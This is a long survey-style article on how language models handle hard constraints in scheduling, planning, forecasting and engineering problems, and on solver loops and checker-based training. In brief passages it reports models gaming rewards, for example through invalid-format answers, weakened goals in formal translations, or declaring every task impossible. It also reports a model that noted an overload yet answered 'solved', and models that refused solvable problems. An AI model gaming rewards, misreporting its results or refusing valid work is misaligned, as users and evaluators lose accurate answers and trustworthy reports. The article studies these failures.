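A test should count unreadable answers separately. In the same audit, they made up 30% of the smallest model's failures and less than 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Dropping them would overstate the weaker model's performance, and counting them as broken constraints would hide why it failed.

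### Cases with no answer

An impossible question about the league might ask who will finish third if A and B both win all their matches. A possible version would have A win all three and B win two. A test needs both, because a model that rejects everything, like those that flagged every set of accounts, would get a perfect score on impossible questions alone. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found models that returned "no solution" indiscriminately, which earned them credit on impossible problems but made them fail solvable ones. The agents in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) rarely gave up. They recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly gave up in one of 1,440 attempts at possible ones.

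Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked 12 models about steel beams and spinning disks, with loads or speeds set at known percentages above or below the point of collapse. The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning that some were impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beams in the main set but rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones, although it calculated the collapse load almost perfectly when asked for that alone. In some replies, it noted that the load was too high but still answered "solved".

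When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 only whether the load or speed was reachable, it rejected all 40 new impossible designs and raised no false alarms. The model appeared to respect the limit or not depending on the form of the question, so a test should use both forms and publish the exact prompts. Making rejection easier can also reduce performance on valid problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Yang and Wang let four models label a problem "flawed" and asked them to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer valid ones.

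The smallest violations raise the tolerance problem again. If the printed numbers are rounded, any beam in the main set that was up to 3% over its limit might actually be under it. A model that accepts such a beam may be treating the numbers as approximate, so the prompt has to specify that they are exact.

### Good scores that mean little

The forecaster that always answers 50% would also pass the league test if it gave every team 1.5 expected wins. Measuring its accuracy would reveal the problem, because the tester knows the team strengths used to simulate each result. An easier check is to change an input that should affect the forecast. If A's past results improve and nothing else changes, A's chances should rise.

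Economists face the same problem when they ask people what a public good is worth, since no correct answer exists. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about water quality. Theory predicts that fewer respondents will pay as the price rises, and that the amount they will pay depends on their income and on how much cleaner the water gets. A model that always gave the same answer would fail tests of these predictions. Two older models failed the most basic test at a household income of $75,000, while the two newest passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score.

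Accuracy scores can mislead too, especially on real events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a test on past events can leak its answers. For example, a tester in 2025 might use a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already been settled can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, leaked their answers this way.

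Search tools can also leak later information. A Google search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned an article about the Electoral College, a connection that became prominent only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A model may also know about events after its stated knowledge cutoff, so the safest questions are those written after its release. Yuan and colleagues used such questions to test the model they trained to reconcile forecasts, but the forecaster that supplied its inputs used a search service with a date filter, so some leakage remains possible. Tests that use invented leagues avoid both the search leaks and the unreliable cutoffs.

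A forecaster can also score well by gambling. Before the 2024 US election, a model could have assumed that one candidate would win and answered every question about 2025 accordingly. Its forecasts would be consistent with each other, and about half the time they would beat those of an honest forecaster who allowed for both outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since one lucky guess can't produce good forecasts in all of them. In the league test, many independently generated leagues serve the same purpose.

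Prompting a model to respect one relation can make it less consistent on another, as repairing GPT-4o mini's forecasts did. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases. An average over all relations would partly hide the increase.

Finally, a result applies only to the amount of reasoning the model did. Leela's failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6 when it searched eight times as many positions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), explicit reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's consistency on reformulated logic questions from 60.3% to 85.4%. It did not improve the larger GPT-5.4 overall, because a sharp drop on questions about "all" and "some" cancelled the gains on nested negatives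 and conditional statements. A tester who tried only one model and one type of question could have concluded either that reasoning helps or that it hurts.

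## Do solvers and checkers remove the errors?

A program that tests a finished answer can also help to produce one, and researchers have mostly done this in two ways. In a checking loop, the model writes an answer, a checker names the constraints it breaks, and the model revises it. In translation, the model writes the problem in a formal language and a solver finds the answer. (The chemistry model FlowER needs neither, because its format has no way to lose an atom.)

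In the workshop example, a checker given the flawed schedule shown earlier would report the clash at the saw, and the model could respond by delaying the chair. The new schedule breaks no rule, so a checker that tests only the rules would accept it, although it finishes an hour later than necessary.

In translation, the model would write no start times at all. This is the workshop in SDDL, a scheduling language discussed below:

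```
resource("saw")
resource("booth")
task("table_saw", machine="saw", duration=3)
task("table_booth", machine="booth", duration=2)
task("chair_saw", machine="saw", duration=2)
task("chair_booth", machine="booth", duration=4)
before("table_saw", "table_booth")
before("chair_saw", "chair_booth")
no_overlap("saw")
no_overlap("booth")
penalize("makespan", weight=1)
```

The goal, given in the last line, is to finish as early as possible. A conventional program turns each line into variables and inequalities. For example, the first "before" line becomes "the table's painting starts no earlier than its sawing ends". The solver then finds the schedule with the chair first, which finishes at hour 8, and proves that no shorter one exists.

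### The checking loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed the checking loop as a general design. They argued that language models are good at suggesting plans but bad at judging them. Their group asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no linked points shared a colour, and found it no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected some correct ones.

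In LLM-Modulo, separate critics therefore do the judging:

1. The model writes a candidate plan and converts it into the format that each critic needs.
2. Programs test the plan against the hard constraints. Language models may judge softer matters such as style.
3. A controller combines the complaints into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, every error, or a suggested repair.
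4. The loop repeats until every hard critic accepts the plan or the rounds run out.

People help set up the critics and clarify the request, but they take no part in the loop itself. Any plan the loop produces satisfies the critics, though sometimes it produces none.

GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the Blocksworld puzzles. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker, it solved 82%, and it solved 70% of the problems in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. When Blocksworld's names were scrambled, it solved only about 10% with feedback, because it rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan and a checker can only reject bad guesses. On TravelPlanner, ten rounds of feedback raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 0.7% to about 4%.

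Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a solver fits the problem, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a loop in which a language model proposes plans and critics check them. They still argue for the loop because critics are easier to combine than solvers. Each critic can test one kind of constraint in its own format, and some critics can be people. They compare the loop to planning a NASA mission, where specialists check the plan for problems in their own area and report that they have no objection.

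The loop depends on the quality of its critics, as *UPPAAi* (2026) also points out. In its setup, a language model describes a system with timing rules, and an established program checks every possible behaviour and returns an example of any failure. ConstraintBench shows why a model's own report is a poor substitute for an outside check. Tso and colleagues asked each model for the total cost or profit of its answer, and each of the six got it wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems, although most ran at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value.

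### Planning problems for a planner

In the system of La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, language models turn an ordinary request into a formal planning problem. A planning program, or planner, then searches for a plan, and a validator's error messages help a coordinating model choose what to repair, such as the syntax or a forgotten constraint. The system allows four rounds and then translates the plan back into prose. An updated version of the paper gives these results for PlanBench, averaged over three runs of 50 problems:

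| Task | GPT-5.4 alone (%) | GPT-5.4 with planner (%) | Gemini 3 Flash alone (%) | Gemini 3 Flash with planner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, names changed | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, names changed | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results, but Gemini 3 Flash made almost no errors for it to fix. If both models ran at their default settings, GPT-5.4 planned without reasoning first while Gemini reasoned at high effort, which would explain much of the difference between them.

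The planner didn't help either model arrange meetings, calendars or trips. GPT-5.4 got 5.3% of the trip problems right on its own and 3.3% with the planner. La Malfa and colleagues found that the answer key counts a travel day towards the stay in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini counted it only towards the stay in the departure city. A planner that receives the problem with the models' count will solve it correctly, but its answer will be marked wrong.

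GPT-5 mini graded the answers, and its scores varied by up to 12 points when it regraded them. Small differences therefore mean little, but the rise from 7.3% to 100% is far too large to be grading noise.

Writing the formal problem can also be harder for a model than solving the puzzle directly. *SokoBench* (2026) tests models on Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, both alone and with a planner. In the planner setup, people supply a tested description of the game's actions, and the model describes only the particular puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did worse with the planner, solving 20% of the puzzles instead of 78%, but GPT-5 mini improved from about 13% to 34%. The planner setup was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

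### Schedules from solver code

*SCHEDBench* had nine of its 13 models write a program to find each schedule, then ran the programs. On the 470 problems with full rewording, 17.4% of the resulting schedules were feasible on average. The same nine models averaged 16.5% when they wrote the schedules directly.

That small change combines large gains and losses by individual models. GPT-5.4 rose from 8.5% to 39.6% and GPT-5.4 mini from 10.2% to 27.0%, but six of the nine models did worse, including Qwen3.5-27B, which fell from 34.7% to 14.6%. GPT-5.4's share of feasible job-shop schedules rose from 0% to 100%. It still produced no feasible solutions for the university timetables or the library set of nurse rosters, which combine more kinds of rule.

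A model writing general solver code can go wrong in many ways, because it has to declare variables, set their limits and call the right functions. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) presents SDDL, a language with only seven kinds of statement, designed to remove most of those decisions. The model states which tasks, resources and rules exist, and a fixed compiler does the rest. The paper compares three methods on 300 job-shop and project problems from SCHEDBench. Each model had one attempt, with no worked examples and no chance to repair errors.

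| Model | Schedule written directly: feasible (%) | Solver code: feasible (%) | SDDL: feasible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 21.7 | 55.3 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3 | 7.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.3 | 3.7 | 23.3 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 1.3 | 2.7 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 56.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 53.3 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 51.7 | not tested |
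| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0 | 12.0 | not tested |

With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B matched much larger models that wrote solver code. Part of the gain came from more of its programs running. When it wrote solver code, 62.7% of its attempts yielded no schedule that the checker could score, compared with 16.0% with SDDL. An agent that reads its error messages and tries again could presumably fix many of these failures, so the solver-code figures probably understate what current models can do with a solver.

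The solver mainly improved the quality of GPT-5.5's schedules and didn't make more of them feasible. With the solver, half of the feasible schedules matched the best known result. When GPT-5.5 wrote the schedules itself, the typical feasible one was 36.7% longer than the best known.

### Checking each step

A checker that runs only on the finished plan may find an error made in the first decision. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that runs checkers while the model is reasoning. It extracts the current state from the model's text, and if a checker finds a violation, it discards everything written after that point and restarts the model from there with the feedback. It allows up to five corrections and returns only answers that pass.

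*State-Centric Decision Process* applies a similar idea to agents. The agent first writes a chain of conditions leading to the goal, such as having a hotel that fits the request. It then acts to make the next condition true, and moves on only if a validator decides from the result that the condition holds. Otherwise the agent tries another action, and after repeated failures it rewrites the rest of the plan, keeping the conditions the validator has already certified.

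On TravelPlanner, this method reached a final pass rate of 61.7% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 65.6% with GPT-4o. The best earlier method in the comparison, Choi and colleagues' ATLAS with Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 44.4%. An ordinary agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 7.2%.

Certification alone doesn't explain the result, because the system also removed options that would break the budget or another constraint before the model chose. The validator is also a language model, so a certified condition may still be false. On two sets of questions that need several searches, its verdict on the final answer was correct 79% and 60% of the time.

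### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A solver guarantees its answer only for the problem it receives. Suppose the model leaves one line out of the workshop program:

`before("chair_saw", "chair_booth")`

The solver now returns a schedule that finishes at hour 6 instead of hour 8, and correctly proves that it is the shortest possible. But in that schedule, the chair is painted from hour 0 to 4 and sawed from hour 3 to 5. Nothing in the output looks like an error, and the schedule seems to be an improvement.

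In the most common failure in Sharma and Sharma's sample, the model listed every task but dropped or garbled some of the order rules. This happened in 19 of the 36 failed SDDL attempts whose causes they found. For one project, the program had all 32 tasks, all four resources and every duration right, but lacked two "before" lines. Other errors are easier to catch. One program crashed because it used the name "Waste Removal Planning" in one place and "North Waste Removal Planning" in another, so it referred to a task it had never declared.

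Better models also make errors that don't crash the program. 5.0% of GPT-5.5's solver programs failed to run properly, but another 41.7% found no schedule or produced one that broke a rule of the original problem. Sharma and Sharma could detect the broken rules because their problems began as structured data, which their checker read directly. Someone with only the prose description couldn't run that check and would see a schedule labelled optimal.

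Some methods test the translation itself. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) changes a number in the model's program, such as a capacity, and checks how the solver's best answer changes. If a step takes longer, for example, the best schedule can't get shorter. But the workshop program that lacks a line would also pass this test, because lengthening a step never shortens its schedule either. This kind of test is better at finding numbers used in the wrong role than at finding missing rules.

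Mathematical proof has the same limit. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) aims to produce planning programs that are provably correct on every problem of a given type, but the proof relies on the formal description of that type.

Even a faithful translation of a problem for a solver can go out of date. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2026) describes a system that uses a solver to assign and schedule calls to language models. The durations and costs of these calls can only be estimated in advance. The system solved the remaining problem again whenever a task ran far off its estimate, failed or created new tasks. In 178 of 1,245 solves, it could no longer meet the budget and had to relax it.

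### When nobody has written the structure down

Translating a request into a formal problem works best when the user states the rules, as in a scheduling problem. If a rule is only implied, the model has to notice it before a solver can apply it. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash might write a formal problem that minimises fuel. Unless the model adds the rule that the car has to be at the car wash, the solver will prove that walking is best.

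Solvers help even less when no one knows the rules. The forecaster who misjudged the Nigerian lecturers' strike had no equation linking a union's threats to its actions, and writing one down would only have made a guess look precise. A solver could still make forecasts about the strike consistent with one another, because the rules of probability hold whatever the union does.

Some tasks fall between these cases because people can recognise their requirements but haven't formalised them, and a model can write the checkers for these itself. Kambhampati and colleagues had a language model list the critics that travel plans needed, with light supervision, and write several of them as code. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) has a model write many small, unreliable checking programs and combines their verdicts. The combined programs judged layouts much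 better than language models acting as judges, and their failure messages could be sent back to the model that drew the layout. But if the same model writes both the answer and the checker, it may misread the request in the same way both times, and the checker will then accept a wrong answer.

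## Can models be trained to respect structure?

Developers can also use a checker during training. The checker scores the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The results depend heavily on what the score rewards. If the training works, the model breaks fewer rules to begin with, which also helps users who have no checker.

### One trip, three scores

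Take the $950 trip from the budget example, and suppose the traveller has only $750. The request has six requirements: flights both ways, a hotel for two nights, a museum, a guided tour, dinner out on both evenings, and a total of at most $750. The plan meets all of them except the last. A checker could score it in three ways:

- All-or-nothing gives 1 if the plan meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so this plan scores 0.
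- The share of requirements met is 5/6, or 0.83.
- A distance penalty subtracts the overspending, as a fraction of the budget, from 1. The plan is $200 over, so it scores 1 − 200/750, or 0.73.

These scores matter only in comparison with those of other plans:

| Plan | Cost ($) | All-or-nothing | Share met | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Original without the tour and second dinner | 750 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
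| Original with a hotel that costs $200 less | 750 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |

All three scores rank the plan with the cheaper hotel first or tied for first. Problems arise when the model hasn't found that plan yet. The share of requirements met is then higher for the original plan than for the trimmed one, although the traveller can take a trip without a tour but can't take one that costs too much. Because this score counts the budget as one requirement in six, a model can score higher by breaking the only requirement the trip can't go ahead without. The distance penalty has the opposite fault. It depends only on money, so staying at home gets full marks.

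All-or-nothing scoring never rewards a bad plan, but it gives a weak model almost nothing to learn from. In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers the same request several times, and training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and answers in groups of four, all four answers score zero in about 96% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

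One compromise is to give any plan over budget a score of 0 and score the others by the share of requirements they meet. The four plans then score 0, 0.67, 1 and 0.17. A plan $5 over budget still scores the same as one $500 over, so some designs also add a penalty that grows with the overspend.

### Rewards for a shared travel budget

HiMAP-Travel, the system of Bui and colleagues that plans the days of a trip in parallel, combines the three ideas. Its main reward is:

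R = V + α Σ s(c) − β max(0, spent − budget)

V is 1 if the plan is valid and 0 if it isn't. The middle term adds up scores for soft preferences, and the last term penalises each dollar of overspending. α and β set the weights. As long as the preference scores are never negative and can't add up to more than 1, every valid plan scores higher than every invalid one.

One model plays two roles. As coordinator, it divides the trip into days and gets a reward of 0.8R, plus 0.2 times a score for reading the request correctly, minus 0.1 for each round of replanning. As day planner, it gets 0.7R, plus 0.3 times a score for its own day, plus a bonus of 0.15 for detecting a problem within its first few tool calls. The planner gets this bonus even if it caused the problem, which is an odd incentive, although it loses far more reward if it misses the validity point.

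After training on only 45 requests, Qwen3-8B passed every check on 52.65% of 1,000 test requests. DeepTravel, a system that plans one day after another, reached 43.98% with the same model, training method, requests and search tools. Because both systems had the same kind of training, the gap measures the value of planning in parallel with a shared ledger and provides little evidence about the effect of the reward.

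The ledger's hard limit also stays in force after training. Without it, the pass rate on a separate set of 180 requests fell from 52.78% to 43.2%, so these results don't show that the reward taught the model to keep within a budget on its own. Results from this kind of training can also vary widely between runs. DeepTravel's ranged from 32.5% to 50.4% over four training runs, while HiMAP-Travel's barely varied.

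### A planning program as the teacher

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate requests into formal planning problems. The only outside feedback came from a planning program's attempts to solve each problem. Nobody wrote example translations, which would have been slow and expensive.

The obvious danger is that a model will leave out part of the problem, as in the workshop program with a missing line, and that training will encourage the omission. Suppose the request is to put block A on B and B on C. A translation that includes only A on B is easier to solve and earns the same reward.

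To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues compared the translations with reference versions. These are averages over four sets of problems from PlanBench:

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B | Program found a plan (%) | Program found a plan for the right problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.8 | 27.1 |
| No training, but repairs using the program's error messages | 49.8 | 37.5 |
| Training on the program's success alone | 39.8 | 25.6 |
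| Training in three roles | 70.8 | 66.3 |

The model trained on success alone solved more problems than the untrained model, but slightly fewer that matched what the request meant. Of the problems it solved, 35.7% did not match, compared with 22.1% for the untrained model. The most common difference was a weakened goal.

In the full method, the model learns three roles. The Actor writes the translation. The Judge predicts whether the program will solve it, and a confident prediction adds up to 0.3 to the Actor's reward. The Editor repairs failed translations in at most five attempts, and earns 1 for a success minus 0.1 for each attempt. The first translation was solvable 46.2% of the time, and repairs raised this to 70.8%.

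It isn't clear why this keeps the translations faithful. The Judge learned only from the program's results, so it got no feedback on whether a translation matched the request. Zhang and colleagues later found that it gave faithful translations an average score of 0.76, and solvable but unfaithful ones 0.48. They take this as a sign that its scores reflect more about a translation's quality than whether it can be solved. That may be right, but their mathematical guarantee assumes that solvable translations are usually correct, which is what's in doubt.

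The paper's comparisons are also inconsistent. On Blocksworld with scrambled names, the model trained without a Judge solved no problems in one table but faithfully solved 13% in another. The main result is large enough to hold despite some inconsistency of this kind, but it needs to be replicated. The result also comes from a small, old model. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all of the PlanBench problems unaided.

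### Learning to turn back

A checker can produce training examples instead of scores. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) observe that worked solutions usually show only the successful path, so a model trained on them gets no examples of noticing a mistake and going back.

Their method, Pyligent, has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate correct solutions. This is supervised training.
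2. It tries problems itself, and a checker marks the steps that break a rule or reach a dead end.
3. A program turns each failure into a new example, in which the right response is to return to the point where the attempt went wrong. The model then trains on these examples together with the successful attempts.

All three stages repeat over several rounds. The model starts near the end of a solution, where little can go wrong, and works back towards the beginning. When it backtracks while solving a problem, the system removes the failed steps but leaves a short note about them, because the model may otherwise repeat the mistake.

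In the clearest test, the model had to get from a start to a goal through a hidden network of points, and it could see only the moves available from its current position. A legal move could therefore lead to a dead end several steps later. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Task | Model | No training (%) | Correct solutions only (%) | Pyligent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden network | Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 3.8 | 76.5 |
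| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 11 | 65 | 82 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest | Qwen3-4B | 0 | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | Qwen3-4B | 0 | 29.4 | 50.4 |

(The paper's abstract puts the Blocksworld gain at 13 points, but its results give 21.)

The gain is very large when the model has to explore and much smaller when it can see the whole problem from the start, as it can in most scheduling problems. Turning back explains little of the gain in Blocksworld, where it helped with just over 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only the Pyligent model solved. The rest of the gain presumably came from the additional practice.

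Models also learn where to backtrack more easily than what to do next. When Beresnev and colleagues trained a model longer on failed Sudoku attempts, it chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles.

### Training a model to estimate its costs

Lin and colleagues used supervised training followed by reinforcement learning to teach a model to estimate budgets, either by giving a range for the remaining cost or by declaring the job impossible.

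Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban. The untrained model judged feasibility correctly 25.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Supervised training alone raised this to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right answer format. It may instead have learned which answer is more common, since Sokoban runs often fail; even Claude Opus 4.7 finished only 56.2% of its puzzles.

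Good ranges were harder to teach. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time, and the effect of supervised training depended on the ranges in the examples:

| Width of the example ranges | Ranges containing the true cost (%) | Typical error of the midpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the remaining cost | 26 | 45 |
| 100 tokens | 47 | 49 |
| 1,000 tokens | over 90 | 170 |

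With reinforcement learning added, the ranges contained the true cost 47% of the time, and their midpoints were typically off by 28%. This second stage therefore seems to have centred the ranges better without making them right more often. The same recipe reached 56.7% for search questions and 78.5% for warehouse costs, so 47% isn't a general limit.

Reinforcement learning failed completely without initial supervised training. The model either called every task impossible or exploited the reward by writing answers in an invalid format. Like staying at home in the travel example, these were easy answers that the scoring failed to rule out.

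### Scoring answers in groups

All these methods score one answer at a time, which isn't enough for forecasts, because each number can look plausible even when the set is impossible. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models on groups of linked answers. They propose a function φ that takes several questions with the model's answers and returns a higher value when the answers are consistent with each other (for instance, 0 if they are and −1 if they aren't).

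They describe three ways to add φ to the ordinary training objective, which rewards accurate or useful answers. A hard constraint restricts training to models that satisfy φ. A soft penalty adds λ times φ to the objective, where λ sets the weight given to consistency. Posterior regularisation finds the nearest set of answers that satisfies φ and pulls the model towards it, much as a forecaster might move incoherent probabilities to the closest coherent ones.

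Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective in all three because consistency alone has trivial solutions. Arbitrage profit, the profit a bettor could guarantee against the stated odds, makes this easy to see. In the invented league, a model gave B a 60% chance of beating C and C a 50% chance of beating B. Suppose B's true chance is 55%:

| B beats C | C beats B | Arbitrage profit | Average squared error | Total penalty |
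|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

A penalty on arbitrage profit alone would score the last three rows equally, including the one that treats a close match as certain. Adding the squared error gives the right answer the lowest penalty. In real training nobody knows the true probability, so the error has to be measured against the actual result, which is much noisier.

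Arbitrage profit was at first only proposed as a training reward. Andrews and Sarkar suggest it because a linear program can compute it exactly for a whole set of answers, while a second model trained to judge consistency would add its own errors. Andrews recommends it as a penalty alongside other training signals, but neither paper trains a model this way.

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common adjustments that improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right, did not reduce these violations. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty on how far a bettor could exploit its answers, using four templates for linked questions. This model became more coherent than one trained on the Brier score.

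That comparison is a little unfair because the Brier score was never meant to improve coherence. But it does show that the penalty works as a training signal and that better accuracy scores don't make it redundant.

Pres and colleagues cite work in which consistency training strengthened sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in models that researchers had built to study that fault. They also cite work in which it made answers less sensitive to a user's opinions. The latter use might also help with forecasts, given how much a stray remark about coffee or optimism disturbed GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities.

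Larger models might become consistent without special training. Pres and colleagues argue that this would need training data covering enough of the linked cases, and that developers are running out of new text. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly coherent in Potash's tests, which is some evidence that special training is unnecessary, although OpenAI may have trained it for coherence directly.

### Does the gain carry over?

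Developers can't train a model on every kind of limit it will meet, so it matters whether learning to respect one helps with another.

Lin and colleagues' cost estimates are the clearest case where it mostly didn't. When they moved models trained on Sokoban to search questions, or the reverse, the models earned only 17 to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task. In two of the three transfers, none of the ranges contained the true cost. Lin and colleagues think that the answer format carried over and the skill of estimating largely didn't. (Rewards on two different tasks aren't strictly comparable, so the percentages are rough.)

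Zhang and colleagues' results look much better. Without further training, their model got 90% on a set of deduction puzzles, 48% on trip planning and 40% on calendar scheduling. GPT-4o, reasoning aloud, got 66%, 8% and 34%. The calendar difference could be chance, but the other two are large. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their model with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the training.

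The new test for HiMAP-Travel used travel requests in which some constraints arrive later in the conversation. It passed 44.34% of those with one late addition and 37.42% of those with two, about five percentage points more than ATLAS in both cases. The kinds of constraints were the same as in training, so this shows that the model can handle a new order of events. Beresnev and colleagues trained separately for each type of puzzle. Their Blocksworld model trained on plans of up to 16 steps and was tested on plans of up to 42, but the rules of the puzzle stayed the same.

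The evidence for probabilities is more encouraging. Matta and colleagues' model stayed ahead on questions unlike those in its training, although new questions built on the same four templates would be an easier test than a new rule. Andrews also describes a 2025 experiment in which Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. The model then did better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, which the training had not targeted. Learning the laws of probability on one set of questions may help with another because the laws are the same for every subject, whereas the constraints on a budget and a nurse roster have much less in common.
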